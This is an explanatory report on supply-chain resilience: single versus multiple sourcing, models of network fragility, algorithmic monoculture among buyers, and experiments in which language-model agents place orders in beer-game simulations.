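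A second supplier is also one more company that can fail. In *Disruption and Rerouting in Supply Chain Networks*, Birge, Capponi and Chen (2022) compare two otherwise identical companies. The first buys an input only from supplier K, while the second multisources, splitting its orders between K and others. If K fails, the first must replace its entire supply and the second only part of it. If K survives and another supplier fails, only the second has anything to replace. They prove that multisourcing is better on average only if K's failure is likely enough compared with the chance that K survives and another supplier fails.

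If two suppliers fail independently, each with a 3% chance, a company that buys from only one has a 3% chance of losing its whole supply. A company that splits its orders equally has a 5.8% chance of losing half and a 0.09% chance of losing everything. Both lose 3% of their supply on average, so splitting helps only if replacing the whole supply costs more than twice as much as replacing half. It does in the model, because replacements become more expensive as buyers seek more of them. But if K is much safer than the alternatives, or if a second supplier costs a lot to maintain, buying only from K is cheaper.

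The theorem fits bankruptcies better than other failures. In the model, a supplier stops delivering only if it goes bankrupt, so a fire that leaves it solvent has no effect on its customers. Birge and colleagues also assume that finding a new supplier always costs less than leaving orders unfilled, which may not be true for an engine block that takes months to approve.

### What an agent learns from quiet years

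All these calculations need the chance of failure, which is hard to estimate from a company's own records. If the foundry has a 3% chance of failing each year, there is an 86% chance that it will go five years without a failure. An agent that estimates the risk by counting failures over those five years would then put it at zero and conclude that no backup is worth any fee.

With a true chance of 3%, this agent refuses the backup for a bad reason but still minimises expected cost. If the true chance were 8%, the backup would save $38,400 a year and the car maker should buy it. But the foundry would still have a 66% chance of going five years without failing, so about two in three such agents would refuse. The others would have seen at least one failure and would put the chance at 20% or more, because counting failures over five years can't produce an estimate between zero and 20%.

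A tail objective does not fix this, because the worst of five quiet years looks much like the best. It can also require more data. Besbes and Rieger study a buyer who learns the best order from a sample of past demand, and they count the randomness of that sample as part of the risk. With the best possible learning method, the worst-case gap between this buyer and one who knows the true demand pattern shrinks with the square root of the number of observations if the objective is average cost. With a tail objective, it shrinks only with the fourth root, so halving the gap takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. The obvious method, choosing the order that would have done best in the past, may never close the gap.

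Underestimating the chance of failure can do more harm than overestimating it. If the car maker overestimates, it wastes at most the $25,000 fee, but its loss from underestimating is not capped at that amount. With a true chance of 20%, going without the backup costs it an extra $71,000 a year. *Facility Location Decisions with Random Disruptions and Imperfect Estimation* finds the same asymmetry in a model of where to place and protect facilities, and adds that guarding against a wrong estimate is not very expensive if the company plans for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing the Risk of Supply Chain Disruptions* (2014) accordingly advises managers to overestimate the probability of disruption.

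An agent might estimate the risk of supplier failure better than a human buyer by pooling records. Five years of records on 200 similar suppliers cover 1,000 supplier-years and, at a 3% annual chance of failure, about 30 failures, far more than a buyer who handles a dozen parts would see. But the pooled figure is an average and doesn't show which foundry is close to bankruptcy. To learn that, the company has to examine the supplier itself. Birge and colleagues recount that in 2008 the British drinks company Innocent noticed that its only bottler of smoothies in plastic bottles was in financial trouble, and began bringing in another. The original bottler went bankrupt in January 2009.

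Simulated failures are another substitute for real ones. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) trains agents that can order from a slow regular source or pay more for immediate delivery. The training runs include supply disruptions at several levels of risk, and the agents are not told which level applies. This training exposes an agent to failures its company has never had, but the modeller still has to decide how often they occur.

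### What a single supplier can offer

The case for one supplier has so far rested on avoided costs, but W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, also saw benefits in the arrangement. According to Hunter's *Minimize Total Cost*, Deming told companies to stop awarding business on price, minimise total cost instead, and move towards one long-term supplier for each item. In a passage included in IRMI's *Deming's Point 4 as Applied to the Insurance Industry*, he explains that a supplier that can expect only short-term business has little basis for improving its production. *Single Sourcing* (1990) adds that the real aim is to reduce variation, since blocks from two foundries can both meet the specification and still differ enough to need separate machine settings.

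Commitment may also make a failure less likely. If a long contract led the foundry to maintain its furnaces better, and this cut the yearly chance of failure from 3% to 1%, the car maker's expected loss would fall by $16,000, which is more than the backup saves. Tuck School of Business' *Strengthening the Weakest Link* describes work by Tomlin and colleagues that compares improving an existing supplier with adding a second.

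There is some evidence that companies with less diversified suppliers recover faster from supply interruptions. Management-Issues' *Rethinking resilience in global supply chains* describes a study that found this pattern by using shipping records to identify interruptions and time how long they lasted. The link may not be causal, because companies with complicated products may both need more suppliers and have more trouble replacing what they lose. Recovery time also doesn't measure how much supply a company lost in the meantime, and a second supplier should help most by reducing that loss.

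Mudambi notes that not every manufacturer adopted single sourcing, even in Japan, and describes a single source with a well-qualified backup as a realistic alternative. For the car maker, that would mean paying to approve a backup foundry but giving it few or no regular orders.

Deming's argument gives little support to an agent that minimises unit price. Such an agent might buy all of a car maker's engine blocks from one foundry this quarter and move the whole order to another next quarter to save 1%. The car maker would be as exposed to a foundry's failure as any committed single-source buyer, and neither foundry would have a reason to invest in serving it.

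## How separate cost-saving choices make a network fragile in theory

The car maker's foundry has suppliers too, and those suppliers have suppliers of their own. Each company decides how much to spend on reliable deliveries and pays the full cost, although its customers share the benefit. Economists have built several models of the network that results when every company makes this choice separately.

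The companies in these models maximise their own expected profit, and none of them uses an AI agent. Applying the results to procurement agents is therefore an inference. It is most plausible for agents that pursue higher profit or lower costs for their own company more consistently than human buyers do.

### A network that can stop all at once

In the model of Elliott and colleagues, every product needs several made-to-order inputs, and a company has several possible suppliers for each. Each relationship works with probability x, independently of the others, and may fail because of a strike, a late shipment or a misunderstood specification. A company can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working relationship with a supplier that can itself produce. That supplier faces the same condition, and so on up to a tier that needs no made-to-order inputs.

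Take the case of two inputs with two possible suppliers each, and let r be the share of companies in one tier that can produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability xr, and both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)². A company in the next tier needs both inputs, so:

share able to produce in the next tier = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

In a very deep chain this share stops changing from tier to tier, so r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)². If u stands for xr, the chance that a given supplier delivers, any nonzero solution must satisfy u(2 − u)² = 1/x. The left side is at most 32/27, reached at u = 2/3, so if x is below 27/32, or about 0.844, the only solution is r = 0. At exactly 27/32, r is 64/81, or 79%, so the share of companies able to produce drops from 79% to zero as x falls below that value.

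| Chance that a relationship works (x) | Share able to produce after ten tiers | Share able to produce in a very deep chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

With ten tiers, output falls steeply as x declines, rather than dropping suddenly at a single point. Ten tiers is realistic for some products. Elliott and colleagues mention that Toyota, mapping its suppliers after the 2011 earthquake, reached the tenth tier and 400,000 items. In a chain this deep, a fall in x from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces output by about two percentage points, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 reduces it by 45. A manager who had seen only small disruptions would have little idea of what the next one might do.

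The edge exists because a company needs several inputs at once. If each company needed only one made-to-order input, with two possible suppliers, output in a very deep chain would decline gradually as x fell, reaching zero at x = 0.5. The edge also disappears if companies can buy on a perfect spot market, where they order only from suppliers they already know can produce. In such a market, about 95% of companies could produce at x = 0.84. The edge moves to a lower x if each input has more suppliers, and to a higher x if companies need more inputs.

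### Why companies stop at the edge

Companies can raise x by visiting a supplier's plant, querying odd instructions or finding another source, all of which cost money. Suppose x is 0.85 throughout a very deep chain. A company that raises its own x to 0.86 improves its chance of producing by 0.8 percentage points. If every company does the same, each improves its chance by 3.8 points, because its suppliers and their suppliers also become more reliable. At x = 0.95, the corresponding gains are 0.20 and 0.24 points. A single company's interests therefore nearly match the whole network's when the network is safe, but differ sharply from them when it is close to collapse.

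A planner choosing x for everyone would never stop at the edge, because the gain there from a small improvement grows almost without limit as the chain gets deeper, while the cost of that improvement stays modest. If the network were worth running at all, the planner would move it well clear of the edge.

Companies making separate choices can bring a network to the edge of collapse over a range of costs and profits. When suppliers are very reliable, a company can invest less in its own relationships, so higher costs or lower profits move the network towards that edge. Once it is there, any further weakening makes working suppliers scarce, which gives each company more reason to strengthen the relationships it has. The surviving producers also face less competition and earn more. These incentives stop the decline but leave the network with no safety margin. Elliott and colleagues prove this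 for products with three or more inputs, and their numerical exercises suggest that it also holds for two.

A small shock to every supply relationship, such as tighter credit or congested ports, can then stop production before companies have time to rebuild those relationships. Companies may remain this vulnerable even if they know such a shock could happen, provided it is unlikely enough. All of them might prefer a joint commitment to spend more on these relationships, but each does better by leaving the spending to others.

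A procurement agent that minimised its own company's costs would count the 0.8 points and ignore the other three, as would a human manager with the same objective. Agents would make the network more fragile if they cut spending that managers keep up out of habit or caution. But they might also make it cheaper to check on suppliers and find new ones, and in the model a large enough fall in these costs moves the network away from the edge.

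A network can also collapse because companies hold too little stock. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* models an economy in which companies hold perishable inputs that cannot substitute for one another, and each company's productivity varies at random. If stocks are below a critical level, a large economy almost surely collapses sooner or later, even though no shock hits all companies at once. Total output becomes much more volatile as stocks fall towards that level, which might serve as a warning. The danger disappears if companies have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them quickly. Agents could be good at switching, but it works only if the alternative suppliers have spare capacity.

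### Who pays for spare capacity?

Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024) argue in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* that suppliers have reasons to build too little capacity. In their model, suppliers invest in capacity before they know what demand or their other costs will be. Buyers can order in advance at an agreed price or wait and buy on the spot market.

Even a planner would not build enough capacity for every contingency. Suppose demand for valves is equally likely to be 1,000 or 2,000 a week. Wages are fixed, and labour, which the valve maker can adjust at short notice, has half the weight in production. The formula for the planner's choice then gives a capacity suited to about 1,580 valves a week, somewhat above the average demand of 1,500 and well below the peak.

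Suppliers acting for themselves build less capacity than the planner would, because competition forces them to pass part of the savings from ample capacity on to their customers. If they build too little, their costs rise, but they can protect their margins by charging more. They underbuild even without rare disasters or risk aversion. When Capponi and colleagues add large shocks to the model, suppliers serve the customers whose needs they fit best, at higher margins, and leave others without supplies.

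Advance orders encourage suppliers to invest in capacity by assuring them of a minimum level of demand. Capponi and colleagues find that the market relies too much on spot purchases, which widens the gap between actual and desirable capacity. An agent told to minimise unit price might wait each week for the best spot offer. If many agents did this, suppliers would lose the assurance they need to invest. Spot markets look much better in the model of Elliott and colleagues because it does not include investment in capacity. Capponi and colleagues propose remedies including subsidies for capacity, incentives to order in advance and measures to increase competition among suppliers.

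A replacement part must also be compatible with the buyer's product. In *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, Ferrari and Pesaresi (2025) study suppliers that decide how closely to tailor their products. A battery designed for one type of electric car is worth more to that car's maker but is useless to most others. If the car maker cannot find a compatible battery, its tyre and camera suppliers also lose sales, and the battery maker has no reason to count those losses. Suppliers therefore specialise too much, which makes supply chains more productive in normal times but slower to recover from disruptions. The weakest link may be an input that rarely fails but is very hard to replace. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that compatibility standards generally help.

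### A careful supplier can harm its customer

Adding suppliers can also leave a network worse off. In *Multi-Sourcing and Miscoordination in Supply Chain Networks*, Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi study a manufacturer that buys a component from two suppliers. Each supplier can buy its parts from one of two fabricators or split its order between them. Fabricators may deliver only a fraction of an order.

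Suppose a manufacturer has two suppliers, A and B, which buy from two fabricators. Each fabricator independently delivers some fraction of its orders, with any fraction from zero to 100% equally likely. A supplier that receives less than 20% of its order cannot cover its fixed costs and goes bankrupt. If A buys from one fabricator and B from the other, each has a 20% chance of bankruptcy, and there is a 4% chance that both go bankrupt. If both suppliers split their orders equally between the fabricators, each supplier's risk falls to 8%. But they now receive identical deliveries and so fail together, which raises the manufacturer's chance of losing both from 4% to 8%.

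A supplier that values its survival will split its orders. The manufacturer may prefer that it didn't, if losing both suppliers at once is much worse than losing one at a time. A procurement agent at each supplier would also split its orders, which would serve its own employer well.

This conflict depends on how a supplier's output responds to missing parts. If each additional part always adds less output than the one before, everyone prefers the suppliers to split their orders. The conflict can arise when output drops abruptly once the supply of parts falls below some minimum, as in bankruptcy. Under other conditions, suppliers diversify less than the manufacturer would like.

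Bimpikis and colleagues argue that penalising suppliers for delivering too few components may not solve the problem, because the problem lies in the overlap between the two suppliers. The manufacturer can instead help with the suppliers' fixed costs, promise them loans in a crisis, or specify in the contract which fabricators they use.

### Two suppliers, one foundry

Suppose the car maker buys valves from two suppliers that each fail in 5% of years. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of years, or once in 400 years. Now suppose both buy their castings from the same foundry. The foundry fails in 4% of years, stopping both suppliers, and each supplier's own problems account for the remaining percentage point of its 5%. Both suppliers then fail in just over 4% of years, or about once in 25.

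If losing all its valves costs the car maker $1 million, the second supplier appears to save $47,500 a year but actually saves about $10,000. An agent that saw only a list of direct suppliers might pay $30,000 a year for the second supplier. An agent that knew about the foundry would refuse and look for a valve maker that buys its castings elsewhere. If it found none, it would stay with one supplier.

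*Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) examines what happens when every company reasons this way. Each company needs one input from the tier above and chooses how many suppliers to have, with more suppliers costing more. Raw material producers may fail together, as polymer plants on the same coast do in a hurricane. Buyers know the general level of risk and how strongly failures are correlated, but not which producers are risky or who supplies their own suppliers.

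When suppliers' failures are slightly correlated, companies add suppliers because each one protects them less. As correlation rises further, an extra supplier is no longer worth its cost, and companies cut back until they have only one. Companies also ignore how their own diversification protects everyone further down the chain. This creates another threshold, where a tiny increase in the risk or correlation of raw material failures causes a large jump in failures downstream. A planner would generally have companies diversify more near that threshold. But where raw material failures are rare and strongly correlated, Titton finds that companies can have more suppliers than a planner would choose.

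In this model, better information can lower each company's risk while making companies fail together. Suppose a hundred car makers each choose one of twenty valve makers, which fail in 5% of years on average. If the car makers choose at random, about one valve maker fails each year and about five car makers stop. If they all know the risks, they all choose the safest valve maker, which fails in, say, 2% of years. Each car maker is now less likely to stop, but all hundred stop whenever that valve maker fails. Titton proves more generally that with perfect information, each company's risk is no higher than before, but either all companies in a tier fail or none do. Companies further down the chain cannot protect themselves by adding suppliers, since all their suppliers depend on the same source.

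The average number of stoppages in the example falls from five a year to two, so the outcome is worse only if a hundred simultaneous stoppages cost far more than a hundred separate ones. They probably would, since customers could not switch to another make of car and parts makers would lose all their buyers at once. A tail-cost objective would not prevent this if each company applied it only to its own costs, because each company's bad years have become rarer. The example assumes that Titton's suppliers can serve any number of buyers at the same price, but a real valve maker with a hundred new customers would run out of capacity.

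### Many buyers using one algorithm

Buyers with imperfect information will still crowd onto the same suppliers if they rank them in the same way, as they would if they all used the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing fails. Their model concerns two employers that each hire one person, but it carries over to two buyers competing for a supplier that can take only one customer.

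Suppose one of three suppliers is good. A buyer using its own judgement ranks that supplier first 60% of the time, and a shared algorithm ranks it first 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the good supplier is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The two buyers choose in random order, and the second buyer takes the higher-ranked of the two suppliers left.

If both buyers use their own judgement, one of them gets the good supplier 88% of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85%, because when the algorithm is wrong for the first buyer, it is also wrong for the second. Yet each buyer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a buyer gets the good supplier 42.5% of the time by using it too, and 40.5% of the time by using its own judgement. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets the good supplier less often than the 44% of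 the time it would have if both had used their own judgement.

If the algorithm is much better than the buyers, sharing it improves the overall result. In this example, that happens once its accuracy exceeds 76%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that several common objections to shared algorithms fail and that the rest are not decisive. Their examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice, where one bad decision doesn't stop production at the next company, as it can in a supply chain.

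### How alike are AI buyers?

Recent experiments suggest that language models make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten agents provide as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)).

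A similar correlation between buyers' ordering errors would make a shared supplier's total orders much more variable. Suppose a hundred buyers each misjudge their weekly order with a standard deviation of 10 valves. If their errors are independent, the valve maker's total varies with a standard deviation of 100. With a correlation of 0.68, that rises to about 830, and each buyer's errors would have to be about an eighth as large to bring it back to 100. Nobody measured these correlations in purchasing, so the calculation only illustrates how large the effect could be.

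Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that agreement between models can look excessive merely because some questions are hard for everyone. Simultaneous errors would hurt the valve maker whatever their cause. But human buyers also misjudge the same difficult weeks, so a fair comparison between them and procurement agents would have to measure how strongly the human buyers' errors are correlated.

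Agents might crowd together even if they knew that others were making the same choice. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from a partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, while two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced agreement, as did telling a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random.

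The closest test of crowding among AI buyers comes from road freight. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 LLM agents each hired one of 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents saw each haulier's price, customer rating and size, and ranked their top three. Hauliers had limited capacity and raised their prices when they turned loads away.

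On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents made the same haulier their first choice, depending on the run. When the researchers kept the set of hauliers fixed, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. As lorries filled up and prices rose, demand spread to other hauliers. The three most popular hauliers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to about 42% by the end of the month. If agents had chosen at random, it would have been 18%. Shippers paid for this shift, as average prices rose by about 80% and their surplus halved.

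When all 50 shippers ranked hauliers by one fixed formula, only 23% of loads got a lorry, compared with about 90% when the LLM agents chose. Companies that replaced varied human judgement with a common scoring formula could therefore converge on the same suppliers even more than companies that used a common language model.

Mixing models from the three vendors had no clear effect on crowding, unlike in Ballestero and colleagues' study. This is probably because the freight agents could all see which haulier offered the best combination of price and rating, whereas no city is a better answer than another. Showing each haulier's remaining capacity cut the top three's share of first choices by about a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, because agents avoided hauliers that were nearly full.

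Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as an upper bound because all 50 agents had the same instructions apart from a stated priority, such as cost or reliability. They did not run the market with human shippers. The simulated hauliers deliver every load they accept, so the simulation measures the effect of crowding when the most popular haulier is full, but not what would happen if that haulier failed.

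## Experiments with AI agents that place orders

Ordering theory mostly assumes that buyers apply one rule consistently. People and language models do not, so only experiments can show how far their orders deviate from the theory. Most of these experiments use the beer game.

### How people play

Sterman found that a formula with three parts explains players' orders well:

order = expected demand + a × (target stock − actual stock) + b × (target supply line − actual supply line)

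The fractions a and b measure how strongly a player reacts to each gap. A player who treats a case on order like a case on the shelf has b equal to a, and one who forgets the supply line has b = 0. Sterman's players gave the supply line too little weight. Most of them also blamed outside events for the swings their own orders had caused. This second mistake helps the first persist, because a player who thinks customers are erratic has no reason to order differently.

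These players did not know that customer demand would double, which might explain their mistakes. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told eleven teams of four business students that weekly demand would be a whole number from zero to eight, each equally likely, and left this on the board throughout the game. This removed all four causes that Lee and colleagues identified, so a player with a fixed target would have passed on each order unchanged. The students' orders still varied more closer to the factory, and they still undercounted orders they had placed but not yet received.

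In a second experiment, another eleven teams could see everyone's stock and backlog. They also undercounted the supply line, and companies near the customer ordered about as erratically as in the first experiment. Companies near the factory ordered much more steadily, probably because they could see their customers' shortages coming.

Experience may not help much. Five teams of logistics managers played an informal version of the first experiment and got results like the students', even though many of them already knew the game. Croson and Donohue mention a referee who took their findings as an argument for automated ordering, but that argument holds only if the software accounts for orders that have not yet arrived better than people do.

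### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each position in the game to a separate copy of the same language model. Every week, each copy received figures for its own stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery. Customers ordered four cases a week at first and eight later, as in the classic game. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

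| Who placed the orders | Mean total cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 |
| Student teams | $3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 |
| Qwen | $728 |
| Qwen with a spending cap and shared demand data | $652 |

The best set-up incurred 80% lower costs than the average student team. Long and colleagues credit this result to Qwen-3 4B in their text but to Qwen2.5 3B in their cost table, so it is unclear which of the two small models achieved it.

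The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage, because a few disastrous games raise the students' mean cost. The median team spent $1,735 and the best team $695.50. Qwen at its best still spent less than both, but GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick averaged higher costs than the median team, even though the table shows their costs as a third lower than the human figure.

Long and colleagues excluded one student team that ran up $208,920, which would have raised the students' mean to about $20,000. Excluding it makes sense when comparing typical performance, but such games matter a great deal for tail cost. In the 25-week version, they excluded a team with a cost of $79,878.50, while the worst run by any of the three newer models cost $8,912. On this evidence, the worst human games cost far more than the worst games of a reasonably capable agent. Some of that gap may come from slips, such as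 an extra digit, that a real purchasing department would catch.

The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the costs in the table are a poor guide to what the best current models would spend.

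The agents may also have known demand in advance, which real purchasing managers cannot. Their instructions named the Beer Distribution Game, and descriptions of it, including the jump in demand from four cases to eight, have been in print for decades. The underlying models could have been trained on them.

### Thirty runs of the same game

Long and colleagues examined reliability by running the 25-week game repeatedly with the same setup, including the agents' instructions and the customers they faced.

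| Agents | Mean cost | Most expensive of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues also compared orders across repeated runs of the same agents facing the same demand. In week 15, the retailer ordered almost the same amount in every run, the wholesaler's orders varied more, and those of the distributor and the factory varied most. Each company's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks went by. The researchers call this growth in variation, up the chain and over time, the agent bullwhip.

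A small difference in one order can make two runs diverge. Suppose the wholesaler orders 10 cases in one run and 14 in another. In the second run, the distributor ships four more cases and has four fewer on the shelf, so it receives different text the following week. From then on, even a perfectly consistent model would order different amounts in the two runs. By the time the extra cases arrive at the wholesaler weeks later, the distributor's larger order has already reached the factory.

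The same spread appeared when Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week for the whole game. There would have been no swings if each of the four companies had also ordered four cases a week, so the agents created the swings themselves.

Human teams differed from one another even more, with costs from $695.50 to $8,784.50 in the 20-week game after the exclusion. But each of these costs came from a different team, and no student team played the identical game 30 times, so the experiment cannot show whether a person is more consistent than an agent. A company does, however, learn the habits of a buyer it has employed for years.

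A common remedy for erratic language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order, and it did not reduce the variation between runs. Taking the median answer worked no better. They conclude that the problem is how the model orders rather than random wording, because it overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on the way.

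That can be only part of the explanation, because a bad rule applied consistently would be equally expensive in every run. For the runs to differ after a vote among 100 answers, the model's answers must often be split almost evenly between quite different orders. If 35% of its answers are 8 cases and 33% are 16, the winner will change from one vote to the next, and the supply chain amplifies the differences that remain after voting.

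### Demand swings and decision swings

To separate the two sources of variation, Long and colleagues divide the variance of an order into a demand part and a decision part:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of orders within one demand pattern

Suppose an agent faces high or low demand with equal probability. It orders 10 or 14 cases when demand is high and 4 or 8 when demand is low, again with equal probability. Its average orders are 12 and 6, and the variance between these averages is 9. Its orders also vary around each average, with a variance of 4. The total variance is 13, of which changes in demand account for 9 and the agent's inconsistency for 4. Better sales data could reduce the first part, but the second would remain even if the agent knew exactly what demand to expect.

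Long and colleagues then calculate how the decision part grows in a chain where every company uses an order-up-to rule with an exponentially smoothed forecast. Each company's target contains a random error with variance σ², independent of all other errors. If one company's target is a case too high this week, it orders an extra case now and one fewer next week, so the error affects two orders and adds 2σ² to their variance. The next company treats these orders as demand and amplifies them by the usual bullwhip ratio, here written G. For the fourth company:

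decision variance ≥ 2σ² × (1 + G + G² + G³)

Exponential smoothing gave a ratio of 2.87 in the earlier valve example. At that ratio, the retailer's decision variance is 2σ² and the factory's is at least 71σ². If the typical error in the target is one case, the retailer's orders vary between runs by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 8.4.

When forecasts change slowly, G is close to one and the demand part hardly grows along the chain. Each company still adds its own 2σ², so the factory ends up with about 8σ². Steadier forecasts limit how far errors spread but do not prevent new ones. The calculation allows negative orders, as the valve example did. Long and colleagues do not suggest that language models follow such a rule, and the calculation shows only that small inconsistencies are enough to produce the pattern they observed.

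### Spending caps

The simplest remedy was a guardrail that limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. This prevented agents from placing enormous orders when they ran out of stock. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini.

Long and colleagues report very different savings for Qwen in two games. The cap cut costs by 3% in the 20-week game, from $728 to $708, and by 22% in the 25-week game. In the longer game, it also reduced the variation between runs from 26% to 12% and the cost of the most expensive run by 45%. The longer game probably gives an erratic order more time to spread through the chain, but the comparison is less certain because it is unclear which Qwen model played the shorter game.

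This cap depends on knowing future demand. The researchers knew that customers would order 184 cases over the 25 weeks, so the cap allowed purchases of 368. A manager who had seen only the first four weeks would have expected demand of 100 cases and set the cap at 200, leaving 16 cases beyond actual demand to rebuild stock after demand doubled. If demand had tripled, the cap would have blocked orders needed to supply customers. Long and colleagues acknowledge that limits are hard to set when demand is uncertain.

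### Shared data and a reworded goal

Telling all four agents what customers had ordered that week reduced costs for every model, by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility raised GPT-4o mini's saving to 69%, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone. Information about stock or goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

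The wording of the objective also affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same goal in this game. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their cost table, Llama 4 Maverick's costs fell by 15%, GPT-5 mini's rose by 22% and Qwen's rose by 70%, although they describe the effect on newer models as negligible. A company that edits one sentence of an agent's instructions would be wise to test the agent again from the beginning.

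### Training together and training apart

The largest improvement came from training Qwen-3 4B further by trial and error in simulated games. An order counted as good if later costs were below the average for the same position and week in a group of games. One model played all four positions and learned from all of them. After training, each company runs its own copy and sees only its own figures.

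| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Mean cost | Most expensive of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained jointly | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The training games used random demand, so the model had not simply practised the test pattern. Its largest order stayed below 100 cases. That is still a loose limit, since customers never want more than eight, but the untrained model had ordered well over 100. Adding the spending cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

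Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four positions on that position's own costs. Orders became slightly less variable, but extreme ones still occurred, and average costs were higher than without training. They conclude that improving each company by its own measure does not produce a well-coordinated chain.

The experiment does not settle whether agents with a shared objective would order more steadily than agents with selfish ones. The researchers tried four kinds of reward for joint training, and the one that worked best also scored each agent on its own costs, from the week of the order to the end of the game. It outperformed rewards based on the costs of the whole chain. The clearest difference between the two experiments is that in one, all positions shared a model and pooled their learning. A pooled model learns from four times as many decisions, and its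 partners are copies of itself that improve along with it, whereas a model trained alone has to adapt to three others that keep changing. Either the extra data or the matching partners could explain the result.

It does give a practical warning about companies that each fine-tune an agent on their own accounts. A software vendor might avoid the problem by training one model in simulation for a whole supply chain, as Long and colleagues did, without seeing any company's accounts. The companies would then all depend on the same model, and on how closely the simulation resembled their business.

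### A textbook rule as the benchmark

Long and colleagues do not compare their agents with a simple ordering rule. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) compares three newer but small models with two such rules, in a game adapted from a classroom exercise. A retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier trade one product for 12 periods. Customers want about 12 units a period, orders take three periods to arrive, and unfilled orders are lost sales rather than backlog. One rule passes on each order unchanged. The other is an order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast and 12 units of safety stock.

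The bullwhip ratios below are averages over three games without a disruption.

| Who placed the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

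With three further games that included a fire at the supplier's plant, the models' average ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. The order-up-to rule also strongly amplified swings in demand, as theory predicts for a buyer who keeps revising a forecast when average demand is constant. In some positions in the supply chain, a company that replaced this rule with GLM or GPT-6 Luna might even have sent its suppliers steadier orders. Passing orders on unchanged performed best here, but it would do badly if demand rose permanently, because it never rebuilds lost stock.

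The models amplified demand largely by batching their orders. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. In a typical game, one GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Orders carried no fixed charge, so batching saved nothing, but it also cost the retailer very little. Storing an extra dozen units for a period cost $12, while buying them cost $1,200, and the score did not penalise unsteady orders. The companies further up the chain bore most of the consequences. Customers were little affected, since every model met at least 94% of their demand in every game, but in five of six comparisons the four companies together earned less than with the scripted rules.

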